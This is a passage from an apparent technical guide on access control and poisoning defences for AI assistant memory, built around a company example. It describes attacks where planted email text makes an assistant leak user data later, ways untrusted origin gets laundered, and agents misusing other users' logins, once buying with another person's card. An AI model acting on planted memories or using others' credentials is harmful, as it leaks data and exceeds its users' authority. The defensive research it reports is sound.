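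Prudentia can also prompt the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action that follows from it. If a colleague emails Ana a list of ten tasks, she can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate calls. But endorsement makes the whole email trusted, including any hostile sentence she overlooked, so it suits short messages that she can read in full. For longer ones, the harness could prompt her to endorse only the value needed, such as one address, as PerMIT's confirmation gate does.

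There is little evidence on how carefully people review such requests. The best available is the high approval rate among Claude Code's users, but most of the requests were probably legitimate, so the rate doesn't show how many they approved without reading. A company could find out by occasionally inserting a harmless test request that the user ought to refuse.

Zhu and colleagues could only simulate the burden on users, by having a model generate three months of Gmail requests and then modelling different kinds of user. MiniScope asked for confirmation on 18% to 60% of requests, depending on the user. One simulated user saw about a quarter as many prompts as under a system that asked about each operation separately, because each MiniScope approval covered a group of related operations.

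MiniScope lets users grant a permission for one use, for the current session, or for all future sessions. The last choice saves the most effort, but it undoes part of the separation between sessions. If Ana chooses "always allow" for sending email, a session next month that reads a hostile message will already have permission to send email. Her company should remove the "always allow" option for sending email and changing records, and keep it for harmless reads.

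The rest of the budget should go to requests that can't be settled by the policy. The harness can allow replies to known addresses and block the memo without asking anyone. It should ask Ana when the assistant requests a tool outside its policy or a recipient outside K, and show her the exact address, where it came from and what the message contains. Even then, she may not be able to tell whether a new address belongs to customer 17. To check, she would have to phone the customer on a number recorded before the email arrived.

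## Restricting which stored memories a session can read

The gateway checks the model's calls, but memories often reach the model without a call. In many systems, the harness searches the memory store at the start of a request and puts what it finds into the context before the model runs. If that search brings Ana's note about customer 17's discount limit into Ben's session, Ben can read it, even though his token doesn't give him access to customer 17's record.

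### How a search picks memories

Giving the model every stored memory would save the harness a search, but long contexts are slow and expensive. *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization* (Lum and Zhang, 2026) compared the two approaches. With GPT-4o, a response took 7.5 seconds when the system selected the memories and 19.2 seconds when it included all of them, and the answers were about equally good.

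Most memory systems select notes by meaning:

1. When the harness saves a note, an embedding model converts the text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. When a request arrives, the same model converts the request into an embedding *q*.
3. The search compares *q* with the embedding *e* of each note, usually by cosine similarity, s = (q · e) / (‖q‖ ‖e‖). The closer the value is to 1, the better the match.
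4. The harness copies the best matches, often five or ten, into the context.

The formula does not depend on who owns the note, so when Ben asks how much discount he can offer, the best match in the whole company may be Ana's note. The MemLeak study by Mudgal, Zhao and colleagues, which Lin and colleagues summarise, concerns this kind of leak.

A pooled memory can also leak information that nobody marked as secret. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the example of a research group whose agent saves one member's preferred methods for crystallography experiments. When a colleague asks what the group is doing, the agent may draw on those notes and reveal an unpublished research direction. Pooling can also cause accidental contamination, which Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) examine in *No Attacker Needed*.

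### Four places for the check

A designer can put the read check in any of these places:

- **Separate stores.** Each employee has their own store, and Ben's session searches only his.
- **A partition key.** All notes share one index, but each carries its owner's ID, and the index considers only Ben's notes when it searches for him.
- **A filter on the results.** The index searches everyone's notes, and ordinary software then removes those Ben may not read.
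- **An instruction to the model.** The harness puts all the results in the context and tells the model to ignore other people's notes.

The instruction isn't an access control, because it leaves Ana's note in Ben's context and relies on the model to ignore it.

### Filtering before or after the search

Suppose the company pools 100,000 notes, of which Ben may read 500, and the search returns the ten best matches. If relevance is unrelated to ownership, the number that survive a later filter is on average

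10 × 500 / 100,000 = 0.05

If the search returns ten notes and a filter then removes those that aren't Ben's, about 95% of his searches would leave him with nothing. The search would have to return 2,000 notes to leave him ten on average. If the index filters first, he gets the ten best matches from his own 500 notes.

In practice, Ben's requests probably resemble his own notes more than other people's, so he would do better than 0.05, but the problem would remain. In an experiment in *Whose Credential Is It?* (So, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a filter that kept only notes attributed to the current user left the agent with no memories in 44 to 48 of 60 tasks.

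Late filtering also exposes forbidden notes to more software. Some systems ask a language model to score each candidate note before choosing the final few. If the filter runs after that step, the system sends Ana's private notes to the scoring model when Ben searches. The number of results left after filtering can also reveal that forbidden notes exist. If Ben asks about a possible merger and gets six notes instead of his usual ten, he may guess that four notes he can't read mention it.

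| Check | Speed | Storage | What can leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate stores | Each search covers few notes | Shared notes need a copy in every store | Notes from a store the harness opens by mistake |
| Partition key | Depends on how well the index handles filters | One copy | Notes with a wrong owner, or a search with the wrong user ID |
| Filter on the results | The search must return many notes to leave a few | One copy | The same, plus clues from missing results and copies made before the filter |
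| Instruction | No extra search, but more text for the model | One copy | Everything the search returns |

Storage is rarely the deciding factor. An embedding of 3,072 numbers takes about 12 kilobytes at four bytes per number, so the embeddings for the whole pool take 1.2 gigabytes. If all 40 employees may read the same 1,000 notes, separate stores need about 490 megabytes for those embeddings, compared with 12 megabytes in a shared store. Deletion is a bigger problem, because removing one shared note means deleting 40 copies.

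Speed is harder to predict. Large indexes usually link similar notes in a graph, and a search follows the links so that it examines only a small part of the pool. When Ben may read only one note in 200, the search may pass many forbidden notes before it finds ten that he can read. With only 500 notes, it may be simpler to compare the request with every one.

A company can also combine the two kinds of filter. Lum and Zhang's system searches only the current user's memories, then removes any that are private to another agent. This avoids most of the waste, because the search excludes other users' memories. In 450 trials with every memory marked private, no agent received another agent's memory. The filter is a fixed rule in ordinary code, so the trials mainly confirm that the code follows the rule.

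### Enforcing the rule in the index

Johnson, Kumankumah and colleagues (2026), in *AIM*, describe a Microsoft system that applies the partition key before the search. Each memory is either public or private, and user *u* may read memory *m* if

V(u, m) = (m is public) or (m is private and u owns m)

The system passes this rule to the index with every search, so other users' private memories never become candidates. Only the user who created a memory may change or delete it, even if it is public.

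The rule is exact, but a language model decides which memories are private. Its guidelines class team meetings and deadlines as public, and health, finances and personal preferences as private. Johnson and colleagues tested the system on 672 simulated interactions with 93 users. The best of five models chose the correct label 96.0% of the time, and the worst 89.5%. At 96%, a pool of 100,000 memories would contain about 4,000 wrong labels. Some would hide useful public facts, and others would show private ones to the whole company. The score weights both errors equally, although exposing a private fact is usually much worse.

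A public label also gives everyone access, which is too broad for a company where Ben is allowed to read his team's notes but not the finance department's. Johnson and colleagues suggest limiting public memories to groups of users in future versions, and warn that anyone can add false information to the public pool.

### Getting the user's ID right

A partition key protects Ana only if the harness searches under the right ID. During development, Lum and Zhang used the agent's ID instead of the user's, which mixed up users' memories in trials that ran at the same time. Their system now looks first for a user ID attached to the request. If there is none, it tries the most recently registered session, then a list of IDs it has already encountered, and finally the agent's own ID. These fallbacks are risky for Ana's company because, with 200 sessions, the most recently registered one may belong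 to someone else. Her harness should take the ID from her login token and return no memories if the token is missing.

The harness, rather than the model, should still supply the user's ID if the company uses a commercial memory service. Mem0's *Preventing Context Leaks When Multiple Agents Share a User Thread* advertises one such service with "entity-scoped" memory, which the vendor says limits an agent to memories authorised for its thread or user.

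A session may also be able to read a memory without searching for it, because many services can fetch a memory by its ID number. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports a test of both routes in a system that several agents shared. The testers used a key that covered the whole customer account and tried to reach 164 memories outside the requester's scope. Fetching by ID returned all of them, and semantic search leaked in 43.9% of attempts. The search also missed 4 of the 28 memories the requester was allowed to read.

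*memorywire* (2026), a proposed common format for memory operations, describes a fix for requests that change a memory by ID. The software looks for an entry that matches both the memory's ID and the agent's ID, and returns the same error whichever one is wrong. Someone who guesses IDs therefore can't learn which memories exist. Reads should go through the same check.

Cached answers need the owner's ID as well. Some harnesses save complete answers and reuse them when a similar question arrives. If Ben's question resembles one of Ana's, he may get her answer, including facts from her memories. *The Privacy Boundary No One Tests* (tianpan.co, 2026) recommends including the customer's identity in every cache key, and enforcing access rules in the database so that they don't depend on each service applying its own filter.

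A memory can also lose its owner after the harness has saved it. *Entity-Collision* (2026) describes a fault in how one memory system extracted facts from saved notes. When Alice recorded a meeting with Mallory, the system stored the extracted fact with an empty owner field. It treated an empty field as "shared with everyone", so any user could read the fact. The developers found the fault before any outside user was exposed and fixed it with one line of code that copies the owner from the original note. Lum and Zhang's system uses the safer default, treating a memory as private if its sharing label is missing or malformed.

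### What agents do with someone else's memory

When a check fails, the harm depends on what the agent does with the note. A study by So and colleagues tested this with login details in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps with 99 users. They put 763 past logins into one pool and retrieved the five best matches for each task. For 84.7% of the apps that a task needed, the results included another user's login. Across 54 combinations of note style, query and search method, this rate ranged from 28.9% to 99.6%. Only splitting the pool by user removed the exposure.

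Agents rarely used the foreign logins they received this way. DeepSeek's agent did so in none or three of 60 runs, depending on how the notes were worded, and Claude Sonnet 5's in none of 30. In a harder test, So and colleagues replaced the user's login for one app with another person's valid login and presented it as the user's. All seven models tested used the foreign login in 80–94% of runs and changed the other person's account in up to 43%. In one run, an agent bought earbuds with the other person's saved card and still passed all nine of the benchmark's checks.

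Stating the owner clearly prevented most of this. The table shows how many of 35 runs used the foreign login:

| How the harness warned the model | DeepSeek | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 31 | 31 |
| Owner's name in a tag after the login | 23 | 28 |
| General instruction to use only the user's own logins | 13 | 25 |
| Owner's name at the start of the line | 4 | 3 |

In a separate comparison across seven models, naming the owner in the same sentence as the login reduced misuse from 92 of 305 runs to 1. However, when memory held only the user's own logins, agents completed three to five fewer tasks per model with this wording.

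The owner's name works only if it is correct. When So and colleagues wrongly named the current user as the owner at the start of the line, the two agents in the table used the foreign login in 32 and 30 of 35 runs. They conclude that the system should record the owner from a verified login when it saves the note, and use the label in addition to separate partitions. Their harder case shows how wording affects an agent under bad conditions, but gives little evidence of how often those conditions arise. Ana's company keeps passwords out of memory, but clear owner labels may still help with notes about customers' addresses or account numbers, where the agent could make a similar mistake.

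### Separating one person's memories

A partition for each employee still lets all of Ana's sessions read everything her assistant remembers. She may have told it about a hospital appointment so that it could move a meeting. A session that books her travel doesn't need that note, and it reads pages from hotels and airlines that could contain hostile text. The harness can narrow the search further by project, purpose and date. For Ana's private notes, session *s* may read memory *m* only if

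owner(m) = user(s), project(s) ∈ projects(m), purpose(s) ∈ purposes(m) and date(s) ≤ expiry(m)

Suppose the session is booking a trip in June that isn't connected to any customer:

| Ana's note | Project | Purpose | Expires | Can the session read it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers an aisle seat | Any | Travel | Never | **Yes** |
| Has a hospital appointment on Tuesday | Any | Calendar | After the appointment | No |
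| Customer 17's discount limit | Customer 17 | Billing | End of the contract | No |
| Hotel for the March conference | Any | Travel | 31 March | No |

Narrow scopes also reduce the chance that harmless notes combine into a sensitive fact. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 288 synthetic cases in which no single session contains the secret, but records from several sessions together reveal it. An agent may then state the secret during an ordinary task that doesn't require it. For example, a regular gap in Ana's calendar, a taxi address and a pharmacy reminder could together reveal a course of treatment. Tests of six memory systems on the benchmark indicate that the risk depends more on how the facts connect than on which facts each note contains. Separate scopes for calendar, travel and health keep these three notes out of the same context, but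 notes within one scope can still combine.

Sorting memories into categories isn't enough if the model can still read all of them. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) tested memory organised by area of life, such as health or work. The method appears to arrange the memories in the prompt without hiding any. Fixed categories cut leakage between areas by 5.7% on average over six models, and categories that the system adapted cut it by 8.8%. These reductions are useful for personalisation but much too small for access control.

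### Who assigns the scopes

The harness should set most labels from information it already has. When session 83 saves a note, the harness can record Ana as the owner, customer 17 as the project and billing as the purpose. It should set the session's own purpose and the task's grant together, before the model reads outside text. A language model can suggest a narrower scope for a note, since a wrong suggestion would only hide the note. Widening the scope should require Ana's approval.

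The company can't rely on one list of private topics for everyone. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) tests privacy with synthetic users whose privacy labels come from individual answers to a real survey, so the same kind of fact can be private for one user but not another. Ana might not mind if all her sessions could read her home town, while a colleague might object. Employees therefore need a way to inspect and correct their labels.

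The harness should look up current permissions each time it searches, as the authorisation server does when it renews a token, instead of relying on permissions stored in memory. Lin and colleagues cite one study in which an assistant kept following a policy after a newer one had replaced it, and another in which an assistant refused to release information because it remembered an earlier refusal, although the user now had permission.

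None of these labels stops a poisoned note in Ana's own partition, such as the false billing address.

### When a hidden memory was needed

Strict scopes make the assistant less helpful. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) found that giving four models access to memory improved their responses but also leaked more private information. The agents brought up remembered details, users confirmed them or let them pass, and the conversation then added to the record. Lin and colleagues cite another test in which a recall policy reduced leaks but also made the agent share less of what it was allowed to share. In the test of structured memory, agents failed to use a helpful memory 23.3% of the time without categories, 24.4% with fixed ones and 20.7% with adaptive ones. Better organisation can therefore recover some of the lost helpfulness, although a filter that removes notes entirely may reduce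 it more than categories do.

The company can estimate how much the restrictions hurt performance by comparing results on the same tasks with and without the hidden notes. If one scope causes many failures, the company can widen that scope instead of giving every session access to all notes.

Some facts belong to two scopes. Suppose Ana takes medicine that must stay cold. With her health notes hidden, the travel session might book a room without a fridge, since it has no information that would prompt it to ask whether she needs one. The harness can prevent this by offering, when Ana first mentions the medicine, to save a second note under travel that contains only "book a room with a fridge". The travel session can then book the right room without reading her health notes.

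## Controlling what a session can write to memory

Read checks can't keep the false billing address out of Ana's sessions, because it is in her own notes. To stop it earlier, the harness has to control what each session may save. Dash and colleagues found that agents typically store whatever the model decides to save, without checking it. One agent they studied also revises its own skills and treats every step that ran without an error as correct, including any step an attacker added.

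Monitoring each session separately isn't enough to catch an attack that plants malicious content in memory during one session and causes harm in a later one. No single session contains evidence of both the planting and the harm (*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, 2026).

### How often planted memories work

*Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) measures this kind of attack on a simulated email assistant. The user is honest, and the attacker can only send the user an email. In one session, the assistant reads the email, and the memory system saves hostile text from it. Many sessions later, when the user asks about taxes, health, money, a legal matter or an identity document, the saved text leads the assistant to email the user's message to the attacker. An attack counts as successful only if all the personal details in that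 message reach the attacker.

The benchmark covers four memory designs:

- A list of notes, which the assistant adds to with a tool when the user asks it to remember something. The harness puts the whole list in every context.
- Mem0, which uses a second model to extract facts from each exchange and merge them with older ones. A search returns the ten best matches.
- Retrieval memory, which cuts past conversations into pieces of 512 characters. A search returns the eight best matches.
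- A sliding window, which keeps the conversation history in the context and drops the oldest text when space runs out.

A fixed set of attack emails would become less effective as models improve, so Das and colleagues used a program that keeps rewriting them. In each round, a model writes eight variants, the program runs the assistant on each, and the better variants replace weaker ones. The search stops after 40 rounds or a perfect score. It runs separately for each topic, memory design and defence, so the emails are optimised against each defence. The attacker knows the assistant's instructions, tools and memory design, which someone could learn by setting up a copy. Das and colleagues tested the best email for each of the five topics on four new cases, three times per case, so every figure averages 60 runs.

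These are the attack success rates without defences, after 100 harmless sessions:

| Memory design | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5, using emails optimised for GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of notes | 85% | 15% | 5% |
| Mem0 | 80% | 85% | 0% |
| Retrieval memory | 85% | 80% | 70% |
| Sliding window | 100% | 60% | 35% |

The attacks worked about as well after 100 harmless sessions as they did immediately, so a company can't wait for a planted memory to fade. The differences between memory designs are less certain. When Das and colleagues reshuffled the harmless sessions 20 times, the standard deviation of the success rate was 43 percentage points for retrieval memory and 33 for the sliding window. The figures for GPT-5 probably understate the danger, because the search never optimised emails against that model.

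### Four defences and the tasks they break

A planted memory leaks data only if the harness saves it, a later session loads it, and the assistant then sends the email. Das and colleagues tested four defences that interrupt this chain.

The simplest rule is to save only the user's own messages. Text from an attacker's email then enters memory only if the user repeats it. But the assistant's own work is not saved either, such as a three-week plan it proposed for customer 17's account. The rule doesn't fit the list of notes, because the model writes those itself and hostile text can influence what it writes.

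Another rule blocks all memory writes once a session has opened the inbox. The session then can't save anything useful from the email or anything the user says afterwards. Notes saved earlier in the session stay in memory, so Ana's harness should save what she has typed and then open her mail.

Limiting each memory to 80 characters may split an attack, with the condition that triggers it in one piece and the instruction in another, so that a search finds one without the other. In a small sample, successful attack emails averaged more than five times that length, but the search program also found shorter attacks. With the list of notes, the attack success rate against Gemini stayed at 85% despite the limit.

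The strictest defence uses taint to block sending. Each session *s* and each memory *m* is either tainted (T) or clean (U), and the harness applies these rules:

- label(s) becomes T when *s* reads outside text or loads a memory labelled T, and stays T until the session ends.
- label(m) = label(s) at the moment the session saves *m*.
- *s* may send email only if label(s) = U.

The attack needs a session that has loaded the planted note and is still clean, which these rules make impossible.

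For Gemini 3.1 Pro with retrieval memory, the defences compare as follows. The last two columns average the success rates on seven kinds of harmless task in different ways:

| Defence | Attack success rate | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 99% | 99% |
| Save only the user's messages | 5% | 89% | 70% |
| Block writes after outside text | 5% | 71% | 0% |
| Limit memories to 80 characters | 30% | 89% | 88% |
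| Track taint and block sending | 0% | 71% | 0% |

If the seven success rates are u₁ to u₇, the harmonic mean is

H = 7 / (1/u₁ + 1/u₂ + … + 1/u₇)

and it is 0 if any rate is 0. Saving only the user's messages cut the assistant's recall of its own suggestions from 95% to 25%. With the other six rates near 100%, the arithmetic mean is (6 × 100 + 25) / 7 = 89%, while the harmonic mean is 7 / (6/100 + 1/25) = 70%.

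Under taint tracking, five kinds of task work almost perfectly and two fail every time, for an average of 5/7, or 71%. The two that fail are answering an email with text the user supplies and answering one with facts saved after the inbox was opened. Blocking writes has the same scores but breaks a different pair. The assistant can still answer email, but it can't recall anything from a session that opened the inbox, whether to answer a question or to write a reply. Ana's assistant would lose much of its value under taint tracking, despite the 71% average.

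Ana's company has a milder option because its gateway already restricts recipients. A tainted session could still email addresses in K, the fixed set on the customer's record, but no one else. That would stop the benchmark's attacks, which all send data to the attacker's own address, as long as that address isn't in K. It would not stop a customer from planting text to obtain the discount limit, so the company would still need the reader labels on internal documents. Das and colleagues didn't test this combination.

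A proof about taint rules also holds only if the code follows them. When Jiang and colleagues ran the benchmark's own taint tracker with GLM-5, 10% of attacks succeeded with two of the memory designs. The inbox search tool had marked the session as untrusted in one part of the program, but the check on outgoing email consulted another part, where the session was still clean. The same fault may explain why, in the original results, taint tracking broke only two of the three kinds of task that read the inbox and then send email.

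With the two write rules in place, Gemini still sent the data in 5% of runs, but those runs may not involve memory either. It also sent the data in 5% of runs when it had no persistent memory, perhaps because the attacker's email was still in the inbox.

### How a note loses its label

The taint rules above label a note by its session, so the wording of the note doesn't matter. Many systems instead judge a note by its text or by a recorded link to its source. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, describes three ways in which such systems lose track of an untrusted origin, and calls the process laundering. In Ana's case, they might look like this:

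- The assistant summarises the stranger's email in its own words, and the note appears to be the assistant's own.
- The assistant passes the address to a trusted tool, which returns it in its output.
- The stranger sends the same address from several accounts, and the resulting notes seem to confirm each other.

Louck tested eight models on attacks that tried to trigger payments, changes to settings or transfers of data. The table shows how often they succeeded:

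| What the defence relies on | Direct attack | After laundering |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84% | 68% |
| The text of the memory | 0% | 68% |
| Recorded links to sources | 0% | 47% |
| Louck's origin labels | 0% | 0% |

In Louck's design, the harness labels each item by the channel it arrived on. As in information-flow control, anything derived from untrusted input stays untrusted, including summaries and the output of any tool that received such input. An untrusted value may drive a consequential action only if two independent trusted sources confirm it or the user authorises that exact action. Removing this exception kept attack success at 0% but reduced utility from 96% to 77%, so the confirmations let useful outside information through.

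The zeros in the table are weaker evidence than they look, because Louck designed the benchmark around the same three kinds of laundering as the defence, and the defence is fixed code that refuses any action those attacks attempt. His tests on four attacks published by other people are more informative. Those attacks succeeded in 38.2% of runs without a defence and in none of 1,152 runs with Louck's. The labels also remained intact in a test with Mem0, which rewrites memories as it stores them, because the harness keeps the labels in a separate record. These results assume that the labels are correct at the start, and untrusted memories can still bias the assistant's answers.

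Louck's rule, as described, could miss false information that passes through the customer database. Suppose a tainted session copies the false address into the free-text notes on customer 17's record, and a clean session later retrieves that record. Every input to the database call is trusted, and the output is too if the company has listed the database as a trusted tool. To prevent this, the database would have to store a label with each note, or the harness would have to treat all free-text notes as outside text.

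Summaries can also carry an influence that a filter does not detect. In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) simulated 200 pairs of online discussions that differed only in whether the first agent to reply was hostile or constructive. Later agents received neutral instructions, the message they were answering and a running summary. A standard classifier scored every summary as harmless, yet later messages averaged 0.141 for toxicity after a hostile start and 0.001 after a constructive one.

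Wang and colleagues found that filtering worked much better before summarisation than after it. Removing hostile messages before the model summarised them reduced the gap to 0.0004, while rewriting the finished summaries left a gap of 0.086. The experiment measured tone in simulated threads, mostly with the small model GPT-4o mini, so it doesn't show how well a filter would stop hostile instructions. It still suggests that Ana's harness should filter and label text before a model summarises it.

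Even an accurate label may not prevent harm. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) reports that when a memory system has stored a hedged remark as a settled fact, adding a note about the uncertainty doesn't prevent the harmful decisions that follow. *The Memory Trap* (2026) describes a failure with no outsider involved, in which a user tells an agent to skip confirmation during a routine clean-up and the agent later applies this to a payment configuration. Because the instruction came from the user, neither a taint label nor a filter for malicious text would catch the mistake. The better protection is to save the instruction with the task and period it applies to, as with the scopes on Ana's private notes.

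### Checking what a note says

Content checks are meant to detect harmful memories. They are attractive because they leave the agent's other functions unchanged. *A-MemGuard* (2025) retrieves several related memories, compares the reasoning each one leads to, and treats any memory that leads to an unusual conclusion as suspect. It also keeps a separate store of lessons from past failures, which the agent consults before acting. *A-MemGuard* reports reducing attack success by over 95%.

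The comparison works only while most memories are genuine. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) describes an attack that floods the store with forged entries, written like the agent's own reasoning, until they are the majority. The paper proposes a rival defence, which could bias its assessment, but the weakness follows from how a majority check works. If Ana has one genuine note about a customer's address and an attacker plants six that agree on a false one, the check would treat the genuine note as the anomaly.

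Jiang and colleagues reimplemented A-MemGuard and tested it on Trojan Hippo with retrieval memory. It reduced attack success from 80% to 70% with Kimi-K2.5. With GLM-5 and GPT-5.4, the rate rose by five percentage points, which is one extra success among 20 cases and could be chance. A simpler check, in which a model audits each memory on its own and discards suspicious ones, reduced attack success to 0% to 5% on the same models. A-MemGuard's method of comparing related memories may therefore be the wrong approach for an attack that needs only one note, though the original might perform better than this reimplementation.

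Even a good auditor has to trade missed attacks against blocked work. Louck had a model score memories from 0 to 100 for maliciousness and varied the score at which the harness blocked them. In 81 laundered attacks and 27 legitimate tasks, he found:

| Block at a score of | Attacks that succeed | Legitimate actions that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 3.7% | 33.3% |
| 20 | 18.5% | 85.2% |
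| 75 | 25.9% | 100% |

The false billing address shows why no threshold worked. A note that says where to send customer 17's invoices reads the same whether the address is right or wrong. *MemForm* (2026) distinguishes attacks that set the text of a memory from attacks that corrupt the evidence the agent learns from. In the second case, the agent may accurately record misleading experience. A content check is a useful extra filter, but it shouldn't be the only basis for letting a note trigger an email or a payment.

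### PerMIT's confirmation gate

Blocking every tainted action is safe but disrupts ordinary work, and content checks that let the work continue miss attacks. PerMIT, published by Jiang and colleagues in October 2026, applies the dual-model pattern to memory. A protected model plans and reads only trusted text, while a quarantined reader searches the untrusted memories. Individual values from those memories can reach the protected model after confirmation. Trusted text includes what the user typed or confirmed and the protected model's own notes, though the notes can't authorize it to use sensitive tools. Pasted text and all tool results are untrusted.

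Suppose customer 17 emails a new billing address, and the same email contains hostile text. PerMIT would handle it like this:

1. On Monday, the mail search returns the email. The harness stores it as untrusted and gives the protected model a handle, which is a reference such as *h1* that reveals nothing about the content.
2. On Thursday, Ana types a request to send the invoice to the customer's new address. The protected model asks the reader to find it.
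3. The reader searches the untrusted memories, copies out the address and cites its source. The protected model receives another handle, *h2*. It would receive the same handle if the reader had found nothing.
4. The protected model calls the email tool with *h2* as the recipient. The harness pauses the call and shows Ana the exact address, where it came from and what she asked for.
5. If Ana accepts, the harness saves a trusted copy of the address for use with the email tool and sends the message. If she refuses, it sends nothing.

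Any value that Ana didn't type or confirm has to pass the gate before a sensitive tool can use it. Taken literally, this rule covers the body of an email, so Ana would have to approve every reply the assistant drafts.

Jiang and colleagues prove two theorems about this design. Action Integrity says that every value *v* that reaches a sensitive tool *t* satisfies

v ∈ Typed ∪ Confirmed(t)

where Typed contains exactly what the user typed and Confirmed(t) contains the exact values the user has confirmed for that tool. For example, the email tool can't use an address from memory unless Ana typed it or approved that same string for email.

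Reasoning Integrity compares two runs, r₁ and r₂, that start in the same state, with the same typed input, random choices and order of events. The untrusted memories may be completely different. If D is everything the gate displays, together with the decisions made there, and B is what the protected model does, then

D(r₁) = D(r₂) ⇒ B(r₁) = B(r₂)

In other words, a hidden memory can change the protected model's behaviour only by changing something that appears at the gate. The theorem doesn't guarantee that what appears there is true or harmless. If the email contains a false address and Ana accepts it, the invoice goes to the wrong place even though both theorems hold.

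Jiang and colleagues tested the gate with different ways of making decisions, including one that accepts everything and one in which the agent's own model decides. Each cell shows the attack success rate, then the harmonic mean of utility:

| Setup | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GLM-5 | Kimi-K2.5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval memory, no defence | 0% / 82% | 10% / 67% | 80% / 54% | 20% / 99% |
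| Retrieval memory, model audits each note | 0% / 53% | 5% / 64% | 0% / 55% | 0% / 91% |
| Retrieval memory, taint tracking | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| PerMIT, accepts everything | 0% / 96% | 10% / 91% | 10% / 90% | 0% / 86% |
| PerMIT, agent's model decides | 0% / 90% | 0% / 87% | 0% / 89% | 0% / 79% |

PerMIT kept every kind of task working, which taint tracking did not. But the gate explains only part of this result. Even when the gate accepted everything, at most 10% of attacks succeeded, so isolation had already stopped most of them and few were left to test the gate. PerMIT also searches memory differently, so its higher utility may come from better search. With GPT-5.4, the plain auditor also stopped every attack and kept more utility than PerMIT.

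The gate also rejects some good values. The agents' own models refused 9% to 14% of harmless requests, and small separate models refused 8% to 32%. With Kimi-K2.5, the harmonic mean was 50% when one of the small models made the decisions, compared with 90% under perfect decisions. A company that wants to use a small model as the verifier should test it with its own agent.

Several limits matter more than these scores. The paper is a preprint, and until it is published, Jiang and colleagues provide the machine-checked proof only on request. That proof covers the single-user core, while some extensions and all of the shared memory rely on proofs written by hand. Jiang and colleagues also leave open how well the gate would withstand emails optimised to fool it, the kind of testing that made Trojan Hippo demanding.

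Approvals are also broader than Ana might expect. Each is tied to one exact value and one tool, but isn't limited to a particular purpose, date, set of other values in the call or place where the value appears. If she approves an address as the text of one email, the assistant can later use the same address as the recipient of another without asking. Louck's authorisations are narrower because each works only once, for one specific action. Ana's company could combine the two by requiring a fresh approval whenever a confirmed value becomes a recipient or changes a customer's record, and allowing reuse for lower-risk actions.

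### Sharing approvals between users

If 40 employees use the same customer notes, each of them might have to approve the same address. PerMIT's shared tier reuses their decisions. Each person counts once per entry, and when *N* people have approved an entry for a tool, the harness promotes it so that everyone can use it with that tool without a prompt. If someone rejects the entry, the harness freezes its promotion and asks a panel of up to *k* people who later need it to decide. In the setting that Jiang and colleagues tested, *N* is 10 and *k* is 31. Twenty acceptances clear an entry, and 12 rejections remove it.

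They also derive a limit on the chance that a poisoned entry gets through in one attempt. If an honest reviewer detects it with probability at least *q*, and the attacker controls *f* identities, then

P(promotion) ≤ (1 − q)^(N − f) + P(the panel clears it)

With q = 0.6 and f = 2, the first term is 0.4⁸, or about 0.07%. The panel adds about 0.83%, so the limit is about 0.9%. Requiring more approvals would barely reduce this limit, since the panel accounts for most of the risk, but better reviewers would reduce both terms.

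In a simulation with 120 users, sharing saved each user an average of 2.36 approvals, or 38%. Jiang and colleagues also had groups of up to 90 agents build shared notes for a telecom support benchmark. None of 12 planted entries reached the shared tier. The notes helped new agents using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 but did not clearly help those using GLM-5. They made no detectable difference in a banking version of the test. When nobody was attacking, unfiltered notes helped more. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 90 agents, the score was 0.88 without the filter and 0.80 with it, so the filter probably removed some useful knowledge.

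Ana's team of eight is too small for these settings because it could never produce ten approvals. If the team required only four and one member were hostile, the first term alone would rise to 0.4³, or 6.4%. The whole company could reach ten, but clearing a disputed entry would take 20 more people who happened to need it. The risk rises further if reviewers make the same mistakes, which is likely if every employee relies on the same model to decide. A small company would do better to have one responsible person confirm each shared fact.

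### Choosing a write rule

The right rule depends on what later sessions need to remember. Ana's company could use this table for each kind of session:

| What later sessions need | Write rule | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Save nothing | None |
| Facts that Ana types | Save only Ana's typed words | The assistant forgets its own suggestions |
| The assistant's work, but nothing from outside | Block writes once the session has read outside text | Anything later in the session is lost |
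| Facts from emails, web pages or tool results | Save them with a taint label, and confirm the exact value before it drives an action | Ana has to review some values |

The harness should treat anything Ana pastes as outside text, even though it arrives in her message. Otherwise, the rule that allows only her words into memory would also allow a hostile email she had pasted into the chat.

To apply the table, the company can work through these steps:

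1. List the tasks the assistant does and note which facts each one carries into a later session.
2. Choose the strictest rule that leaves those tasks working. A travel session needs Ana's seat preference but nothing from a hotel's website, so it can save only what she types.
3. Set the taint label from the session before any model summarises the text. Keep the label and the original source outside the text of the note.
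4. Decide which actions require a confirmed value. For Ana, these would include new recipients and changes to billing details.
5. Run the company's own tasks with the rule on and off, and report the result for each kind of task. An average could hide the fact that replies to customers have stopped working.
6. Attack the system through every tool that reads outside text, and check that each one sets the same label. Such a test could have revealed the fault in the benchmark's taint tracker.

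Das and colleagues compared defences for several patterns of use. Retrieval memory did best in all of them, but the best rule for writes varied. Blocking writes suited users who mostly wanted the assistant to recall facts, while saving only the user's messages suited heavy email users. Ana answers email all day and wants the assistant to remember what customers wrote, so neither rule is enough for her. She needs labelled notes and confirmation for at least her billing sessions.

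### Quarantine and rollback

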